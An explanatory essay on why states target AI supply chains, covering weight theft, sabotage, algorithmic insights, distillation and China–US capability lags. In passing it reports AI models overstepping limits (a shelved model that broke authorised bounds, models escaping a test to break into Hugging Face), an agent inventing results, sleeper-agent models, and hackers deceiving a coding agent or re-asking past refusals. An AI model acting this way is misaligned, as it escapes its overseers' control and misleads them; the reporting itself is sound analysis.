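# Why hostile states target AI and advanced computing supply chains: model theft, sabotage and faster research

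## The argument and the assets at stake

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are the product of a long supply chain, from chip designers and factories to the laboratories that train the models. A government could copy a model from a rival country's laboratory to avoid the cost of building one, or it could damage the rival's models or the factories and data centres they depend on. Some national security analysts conclude that AI developers and their suppliers are unusually attractive targets for foreign spies and saboteurs. Most of this literature concerns China and the United States. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), one reason for the American focus is that the leading AI companies and most of their computing resources are in the United States.

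### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. To train a language model, a computer hides the next word of a passage, has the model predict it, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words, using thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months. A later stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks such as writing software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training.

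Inference means running the trained model to get answers or work from it, without changing its weights. Training and inference both use computing power, usually called compute. Developers have also raised performance by using more compute for inference. Bengio and colleagues describe "inference-time scaling", in which the model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still needs compute to run it.

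*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. The resulting model is a set of files. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a single commercial hard drive. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the engineers who produced it. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

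Acharya and Delaney report in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level on the problems of a leading mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. An unreleased model is one that its developer is testing or using internally. At the other extreme are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

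### The supply chain

Every stage behind the finished weights holds something that a state could copy, divert or break.

| Link | What happens there | What a state could take | What a state could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out processors that perform vast numbers of multiplications at once. | Blueprints that would shorten its own chip programme | The design itself, through a hidden flaw that every copy of the chip would carry |
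| Chipmaking equipment | A few specialised suppliers build the machines that print circuits on silicon. | Machine designs and engineering know-how | The supply of machines and spare parts, which factories need to expand or keep running |
| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into chips. | Production methods, or finished chips through front companies | The factory's output, through an attack on the plant or its power supply |
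| Software | Drivers, programming tools and shared code libraries connect the model to the chips. | Private source code, and any passwords or keys stored with it | A widely used library, through a malicious change that reaches every laboratory that installs it |
| Data centres | Operators run the chips that train models and serve users. | Weights in the machines' memory, customers' data or computing time | Buildings, power and cooling, which would halt training and cut off users |
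| The laboratory | Researchers choose the data and methods and run experiments. | Training data, research plans and algorithmic insights | The training data or code, so that the model comes out with a hidden fault |
| Finished weights | The developer stores, tests and deploys the model. | The model itself | The working copy, through deletion or quiet alteration |

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. They can be held in documents, code or a researcher's memory, and a state that obtained them could use them in its own models for years. RAND, an American research organisation, treats them as an asset separate from the weights and identifies 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain them.

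Physical goods can be diverted as well as stolen. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted Nvidia chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Data centres also depend on electricity, water and telecommunications from outside the supply chain. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that the dependence now runs both ways, since operators of power grids and communications networks increasingly rely on AI. Attackers can also get in through people at every link in the chain. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect American AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, with personnel security as a separate branch alongside hardware, software and facilities.

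### The argument in six premises

Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published the article in the first half of 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan.

Covino and Delaney begin with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose successful model persuaded many observers that the American lead in AI was narrow. They argue that the theft of unreleased models from American laboratories is a greater danger to the United States than released products such as ChatGPT, which get the public attention. China could use a stolen model in military and cyber operations, and its developers could use it to build their next generation of models. Covino and Delaney also describe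 a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would steal a large model and use distillation to pass its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. This approach could let the developers get around American limits on chip sales and profit from billions of dollars of American research. Covino and Delaney then discuss sabotage, and finally list recent intrusions to address whether Chinese hackers are capable of such attacks.

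Broken into steps, the reasoning rests on six premises.

1. **The best models are unreleased, and they would be useful to whoever got them.** This joins a claim about timing, that laboratories hold models well ahead of the public ones, to a claim about use, that a foreign government could draw military or economic value from them.
2. **Taking a model costs far less than building one.** The comparison is between an intelligence operation and a training run of nearly $1 billion. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.
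3. **A stolen model would speed up the taker's own AI research.** Some internal models exist to automate parts of AI research or to produce training data, so the taker would acquire a research tool as well as a finished product.
4. **Access also permits sabotage.** Covino and Delaney cite experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed evaluations and later behaved maliciously. Harm could spread widely, because only a handful of providers build the models on which other sectors depend, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, warns. The premise does need more than theft does: an intruder who can read a file cannot always change it.
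5. **Export controls on chips raise the worth of theft.** Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring goods abroad. A state that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model gains more from a finished one. Washington is still tightening these limits: in November 2026 it restricted remote access to advanced American chips, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*. The same limits make a stolen model harder to run.
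6. **Theft and sabotage are feasible.** Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop the most sophisticated attackers, nation-states among them. RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), had already counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recovery.

The arguments about theft and sabotage depend on different conditions. Theft is worthwhile only if an unreleased model is useful, costs less to steal than to build, and is within a thief's reach. Faster research and chip controls increase the gain from theft, but it could be worthwhile without either. Sabotage requires only that the attacker can get into a system its rival relies on. A state with no chips to run a stolen model and no AI industry to speed up could still gain by corrupting a model that its rival's armed forces use. Evidence that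 stolen models are hard to exploit would therefore weaken the argument about theft but barely affect the one about sabotage.

### Attractive targets and vulnerable ones

Delaney and Acharya write that stealing a finished American model could be "far more attractive than building one from scratch". Attractiveness in this sense is comparative. A target is attractive when the expected gain from attacking it exceeds the expected cost, and when the attack also beats the other ways of getting the same benefit. The net gain can be written as

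p × V − C − q × R

where p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is the value of success to the attacker, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and R is the cost of the retaliation that would follow. In a theft, V is what the stolen asset is worth to the thief. In sabotage it is what the rival's loss is worth to the saboteur.

Whether a model is worth stealing depends heavily on the alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is worth $1 billion to a state, an operation to steal it costs $50 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and the expected cost of retaliation (q × R) is $20 million. The expected gain is $100 million, which leaves $30 million after costs. Now suppose that the state can download a free open-weight model that gives it 80 per cent of the same benefit. The stolen model would add only $200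 million of value, so the expected gain falls to $20 million. The operation now loses $50 million on average, although it is no more difficult or expensive than before.

Comparing theft with building a model from scratch therefore overstates the value of theft, because a state can also pay for access to a foreign model, distil one from its outputs or wait for its release. Theft is valuable largely because it gets the state a model months sooner. Delaney and Acharya accept that a state can wait, but argue that one that wants to move from close follower to the leading edge would have to steal internal models while they are new.

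A vulnerable target is one that an attacker could breach without much trouble. The weights of an unreleased frontier model may sit on an isolated network, behind guards and strict limits on who may enter. An attempt to steal them would probably fail, but they could be valuable enough to justify trying, which makes them an attractive target despite the protection. An unprotected server that holds a copy of an open-weight model is easy to breach, but nobody has a reason to do so because the same files are on the developer's website. Better protection lowers p and raises C, so enough of it would make any target unattractive. The amount needed depends on V, which the defender does not control and may not know.

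In this argument, a state is hostile when it tries to take or damage another country's AI assets without the owner's consent, whether through its own agencies or through companies and hackers who work for it. The term can apply to any country and does not imply who is in the right. Johnson mentions two attacks from the past year, in which Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres and Ukrainian drones struck the Russian online retailer Wildberries. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, but from the position of a Russian company it was still the hostile state. The United States, which appears in most of this literature as the victim, would also be a hostile state if it broke into a Chinese laboratory.

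### The policy case and what followed

The Cipher Brief labelled the article as opinion, and its purpose was to persuade the US government to act. Covino and Delaney consider one attacker and one victim. They do not estimate what a theft would cost China or how likely it would be to fail, and they do not ask how quickly a stolen model would go out of date. Their claim that China has strong incentives is plausible, but a reader cannot check it against the definition of an attractive target from their evidence alone. They recommended that the federal government

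- work more closely with developers, so that officials understand internal models before a foreign intelligence service does;
- have the intelligence agencies identify state efforts against AI developers and share what they find, through classified and unclassified channels;
- publish and regularly update voluntary guidelines for securing internal models, and consider requirements for models that companies store or train abroad;
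- designate "AI and Advanced Computing" as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency to support it;
- encourage the industry to set up a centre for sharing information about threats.

There has since been progress on parts of this list. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted by the law firm Sidley (2026) in *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*. According to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation, the order also created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can let the government test powerful new models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, has drafted voluntary guidance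 on the security of AI data centres and took comments until 25 September 2026, as Mondaq reported in *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *The AI Security Landscape* its mechanism for sharing information about threats to frontier AI, which performs some of the functions of the centre that Covino and Delaney wanted.

The US government has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure*, defines critical infrastructure as the equipment, sites and computer systems that government, public health and the economy need for their essential work. The government recognises 16 sectors, and companies in them get federal help that is often free, such as incident response, security software and early intelligence about threats. In June, the American Security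 Project (2026) proposed in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* that AI data centres become the seventeenth sector. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a broader sector covering models, weights, chips and data centres. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to get this protection one day, perhaps within the existing sectors for information technology or telecommunications, but he predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

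A September commentary in SC Media, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, still described AI as undesignated, and later announcements do not indicate a change. The White House's later plan to reorganise its cybersecurity teams, as reported in EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, adds staff and defence programmes but no new critical infrastructure sector. An administration statement of 2 December 2026, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), named AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers as a separate group from "our critical infrastructure providers".

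## What an unreleased model would give a state that took it

Events in 2026 support the premise that laboratories hold models well ahead of the public ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, examined Claude Mythos Preview, which its American developer Anthropic had not released to the public. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. In mid-July public rankings still left Mythos out because it was unreleased, according to RANE's *China Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026). A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* says Anthropic had Mythos internally by February. If that is right, the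 company had the model at least five months before the public could use it.

OpenAI has also withheld models or capabilities from the public in three cases. It sells GPT-6 Astra but limits its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Software has checked many of the proofs, but OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors.

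A government can also end public access to a model that has already been released. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic in June to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Such an order cuts off legal access to a model, which makes theft more attractive to a state that wants it.

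These cases show that unreleased models exist and that some are very capable, but not how large the gap usually is, because outsiders can rarely test a model before its developer chooses to show it.

### Capability, safeguards and knowledge

A stolen model could be more capable than anything the state that took it can build. It would also come without most of the developer's safeguards, and it would show the state what its rival can do.

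Developers use these safeguards to catch spies who use their products. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group that it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The hackers had convinced Anthropic's coding agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, that it was doing defensive security tests. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, they gave it an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the campaign because the agent ran on Anthropic's own service, but it could not have watched a stolen copy running on the hackers' machines. Monitoring, user bans and request filters also run on the developer's service, so they would not apply to a stolen copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but UK AISI notes that someone who holds the weights can often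 reverse that training easily.

Open-weight models already offer the same freedom from safeguards at no cost. When UK AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once the weights are public. A stolen model's lack of safeguards therefore adds to its value only for tasks that open-weight models cannot do.

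A stolen model would help a state learn what its rival can do, which is useful even if the state never puts the model to work. An intelligence service could test the model against copies of its own networks, learn which attacks the rival can automate, and fix the weaknesses it finds. It might also discover that the model is worse than the publicity suggests. Much of this information would also be in the developer's test reports, which are smaller than the weights and may be easier to steal. The information becomes much less useful once the developer releases the model, because anyone can then test it.

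### Use in cyber operations

Hacking is the best-documented direct use of a stolen model, because government institutes measure how well models can hack and publish the results. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack. It estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave the task to Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two finished in six and seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight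 model at hacking, reached step 11 on average.

The institutes also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading US models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the scores are closer to what a thief with the weights would get than to what a paying customer gets.

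Ten attempts per model are too few to measure success rates precisely, and the difference between one in ten and seven in ten matters less in a simulation than it would on a real network. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are also cheap, since UK AISI puts a full-length run at roughly $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a guarded network, the first failure could end the operation, so the more reliable model would be worth much more than the price of a few extra runs.

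State hackers have meanwhile achieved a good deal with models that anyone can get. The opinion article *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Lee also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 that ran with almost no human direction. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm that analysed the attack could not tell which model the hackers used.

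Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A stolen frontier model would add little to that kind of espionage. It would help most against well-defended targets, where an attacker needs flaws that have no patch yet. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

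Theft would also leave defenders less time to prepare. UK AISI regards the months before an open-weight model matches a closed one as time for defenders with access to the closed model to find and fix weaknesses. If a hostile state steals the closed model at the start of that period, it can attack while defenders are still making repairs.

### Military use

There is little public evidence on other military uses. Covino and Delaney write in The Cipher Brief that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, and they infer that it would use stolen ones too. It is reasonable to infer that the military would be willing to, but they do not name a weapon, plan or intelligence product that a model improved, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

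A military could use a language model to translate intercepted messages, write software or plan supplies. A free open-weight model may do much of this work nearly as well, and a military can adapt it openly, with help from its developer. A stolen model could be more useful in weapons research. Covino and Delaney point out that companies report PhD-level ability in physics and biology, which matter for weapons, and OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that an unreleased model can contribute to advanced mathematics. Turning such research into a better weapon would still take experiments, factories and years of testing.

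### How far China is behind

The capability lag is the time by which one country's best model trails another's. Some observers thought it had disappeared in July 2026, when Kimi K3 beat the leading public US models in tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website or program that users see. Axios headlined its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If the lag had really disappeared, a model would have to be well ahead of the released ones to be worth stealing.

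Measurements in months produce different results. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the developer's own estimate for that model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a more recent comparison by Epoch AI.

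| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 months |
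| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind on the results the company chose to report. On tests that CAISI chose in advance, including two with unpublished questions, the same model matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Developers can prepare for published tests, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many laboratories buy training data for the ones they are behind on. The lag also varies by task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath,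 a mathematics test on which some US models score close to 90 per cent. Even within hacking, UK AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on long attacks.

Estimates of the lag also depend on how it is calculated. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts the time since the leading US model was no better. A lag in months need not match a gap in points, because developers release models at intervals, and one big release can widen the gap in points overnight while the count of months starts from zero. In 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models four months and 8 points behind, although the frontier gains fewer than 5 points in an average four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines drawn through each country's results. CAISI also fits trend lines.

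Some reports of a vanishing lead are based on test scores rather than time. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind their US rivals, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 per cent figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one set of tests, LiveBench, and does not show how long DeepSeek would need to catch up.

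A lag of four to eight months fits the broader measurements better than the claim that China has caught up. Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend, as the blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3*. The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation could push it to nine months.

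Nearly all these figures describe released models. A state that stole an unreleased model would gain the time by which it trails the laboratory's released models, plus the months by which the unreleased model is ahead of them.

### How quickly the advantage disappears

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, or 1.25 points a month if the yearly figure is rounded up to 15. At that rate, a state that is seven months behind and steals a model exactly at the frontier would gain about 9 points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the state's own developers keep up their pace, they will match the stolen model in about seven months. With a four-month lag, the gain would be 5 points and would last four months.

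| Months after the theft | Points left with a 7-month lag | Points left with a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A state that is further behind gains more from the theft, and for longer. Summed over every month, the advantage is about 31 point-months for a state seven months behind and 10 for a state four months behind, so the total triples while the lag less than doubles. If the stolen model were also three months ahead of the public frontier, a state seven months behind would start with a 12.5-point advantage and keep some of it for ten months.

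The calculation assumes that the theft does not change how fast the state develops its own models. A state that used the stolen model for AI research might speed up, and one without enough chips to run it would get less than the full gain. In either case the rival's developers keep working, so when the state's own models catch up with the stolen one, the state is still seven months behind the frontier unless something else has changed.

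Index scores are also a poor guide to a model's practical worth. They can understate a gap, as in the browser test. A model that takes full control of its target half the time is more useful to an attacker than one that never does, even if their average scores are only a few months apart. Scores can also overstate a gap when an older model is good enough, as seems true for much routine espionage. And what a state gets from a model can outlast the model's advantage. Hackers who spent the first month collecting unknown software flaws could use them until somebody repaired them, even if a better model had come out by then.

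A state that took an unfinished model may also have trouble getting it to work. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased because it did not reliably keep within its limits, and such a model could attack networks that the spy agency running it had not chosen. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when its models in a supposedly isolated test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Released models have faults too. The agent in the 2025 espionage campaign exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so its operators had to check them. A thief may have only the weights, without the training records that the developer's engineers can use to study such faults.

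Time spent on repairs shortens the period in which the stolen model is ahead. If repairs take two months, a state with a seven-month lag keeps about half of the total advantage, and a state with a four-month lag keeps a quarter.

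## Three ways to take a model's capabilities cheaply

A stolen model loses its lead within months, so stealing one is worthwhile only if it costs far less than building one. Covino and Delaney's second premise is that it does. The premise is hard to test because people use "model theft" for three different acts: copying a model's weights, learning the developer's algorithmic insights, and distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of the developer's model, without access to the developer's files. For example, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026.

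| | Copying the weights | Learning the insights | Distilling from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker has afterwards | The model itself, ready to run | Methods for use in every model it trains | Training data, and a better model of its own once it has trained on them |
| What the taker still lacks | Chips to run the model, the training data, and engineers who know the model's faults | Chips, data and engineers to apply the methods | The original weights, and any ability that its questions did not draw out |
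| Position under US law | A crime | A crime if someone takes secret code or documents; usually lawful if a rival works the method out from a released product | A breach of the developer's terms of use; probably a crime if the taker uses false identities or stolen passwords |
| Can it reach an unreleased model? | Yes | Yes | Normally no |

### Copying the weights

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home broadband, carries 100 million bits every second. The transfer would therefore take

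8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At two bytes per weight, the transfer would take about 44 hours. CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites an Epoch AI projection that it will pass $1 billion by 2027. On these figures, a thief could copy the resulting model over an ordinary internet connection in a day or two.

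However, the transfer takes less time and money than the rest of the operation. First, somebody has to break into the developer's network or recruit an employee, which may take years and still fail. After the transfer, the state needs hardware to run the model. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, ten chips could just hold a one-terabyte model, with no room for the working data it produces as it answers. A state that wanted thousands of analysts or hackers to use the model would need many such sets. It would also need engineers who can spread a model of that size across many chips, because the stolen files may not include the developer's software for this. The developer will keep correcting and extending its model, but the stolen copy will not improve unless the state pays to train it further.

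The cost of the training run also leaves out much of what the developer spent. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites analysts who estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Only part of that should be attributed to V3, because DeepSeek can use the hardware for other models. Even so, a thief who took a finished model would avoid the cost of the failed experiments as well as the successful run.

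The second premise, that copying a model costs far less than training it, is correct, but few states would save the whole difference. China's developers would have to keep training their own models after a theft, so the theft would add to China's spending but save it time. A state with no AI industry would probably never have paid for a frontier training run.

Breaking into a computer to copy model weights is a crime under US law, and a separate federal statute punishes stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. These laws are unlikely to deter an intelligence officer working from his home country. Keeping a model private doesn't rule out this kind of theft, because the weights exist as files once training ends, and earlier versions exist during training.

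### Learning the algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by when developers use them. Some, such as a better network design or a new way of cleaning data, improve the initial training. Others improve the model afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make later answers more useful. A third group makes the finished model run faster, or gets better answers from it without changing its weights.

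Many of these ideas are small. A method that took a laboratory months to find may fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said that even the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and are harder to steal. An insight's size has little to do with its value, so a laboratory's most important secrets may be small.

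Engineers need to know a method to use it, so the knowledge is also spread across many people. That makes it harder to guard than model weights, which a laboratory can keep on a few secure servers. Outsiders can also work out some insights from a released product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, a concept that rivals could easily notice and imitate. But a subtle change to the training process may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

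To show what insights are worth, they cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If *t* is the number of months of progress, the share of the original compute that a developer still needs is

2^(−*t*/8).

After twelve months of improvements, getting the same result takes about 35 per cent of the original computing power, so the same chips can do nearly three times as much. Suppose a training run needs 24,000 chips for three months. A state that learned eight months' worth of improvements could get the same result with 12,000 chips, and one that learned sixteen months' worth could do it with 6,000. For a country that cannot buy enough chips, this would be like doubling or quadrupling its supply.

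Those examples are close to the upper limit of what a thief could expect to gain, because the eight-month figure describes the progress of the whole field, much of which researchers published openly. One laboratory's secrets can be worth no more than its lead over what other developers already know, and China's developers know a great deal. The figure also predates most of the recent gains in post-training and inference. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how far a leading laboratory's private methods are ahead of its rivals'.

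Better methods do not replace chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the roughly threefold annual gain from better methods, this multiplies developers' effective compute by about fifteen each year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples, methods account for about two-fifths of that growth. A state that stole every new insight but never added a chip would still fall behind by a factor of five each year.

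A stolen insight can nevertheless stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what would have happened if someone had stolen the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before their inventors published them. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. They conclude that some insights are more strategically valuable than any single model. Whether that holds depends on the thief's resources. An intelligence service without access to chips, data or engineers could do little with a training technique except pass it to someone better equipped. China's developers have all three in some quantity, which makes insights a better target for China than for most states.

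An insight loses its value when others discover it independently, which may take weeks or years. That risk is higher with a rival that has many good researchers, who may already be close to the same idea.

Whether it is illegal to learn an insight depends on how it is learned. An employee who copies secret code for a foreign company commits a crime. If the employee instead reveals too much in conversation, they may have broken only a confidentiality agreement, and the listener may have done nothing illegal. A rival can usually study a released model and work out how it was built without breaking the law, because American trade-secret law permits reverse engineering. Insights can also show a state work that is further from release than any finished model, because a laboratory has an idea before it trains the model that uses it.

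Someone who steals the weights also learns some of the model's design, including how many layers the network has and how they connect. But the files do not contain the training data or a record of the training steps, so the thief would have to guess much of how the model was made.

### Distilling from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the same answers. The method is common and often legitimate. American laboratories distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and OpenAI sells tools that let its customers do something similar.

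CNAS describes four uses that a developer can make of somebody else's model:

- It can have the teacher write new training material, such as programming tasks with solutions.
- It can collect the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before an answer, and train the student to reason in the same way.
- It can use the teacher to clean a set of data, by removing duplicates and finding subtle mistakes.
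- It can have the teacher mark the student's work, so that the student learns which of its attempts succeeded.

Only some of these methods involve copying answers. When the teacher model grades the student model's work instead, the student may solve a problem in a way the teacher never would have.

Buying a model's answers is cheap compared with training a model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million. A developer that used subscriptions or resellers might have paid less.

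The buyer still needs a student model with a broad knowledge of language and the world, which comes from expensive initial training, and training it further on the teacher's answers takes more compute. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, states that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. A former engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it lets developers reuse the result of one expensive query.

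### What the US government and companies have reported

Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. OpenAI later told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, has since published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

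| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
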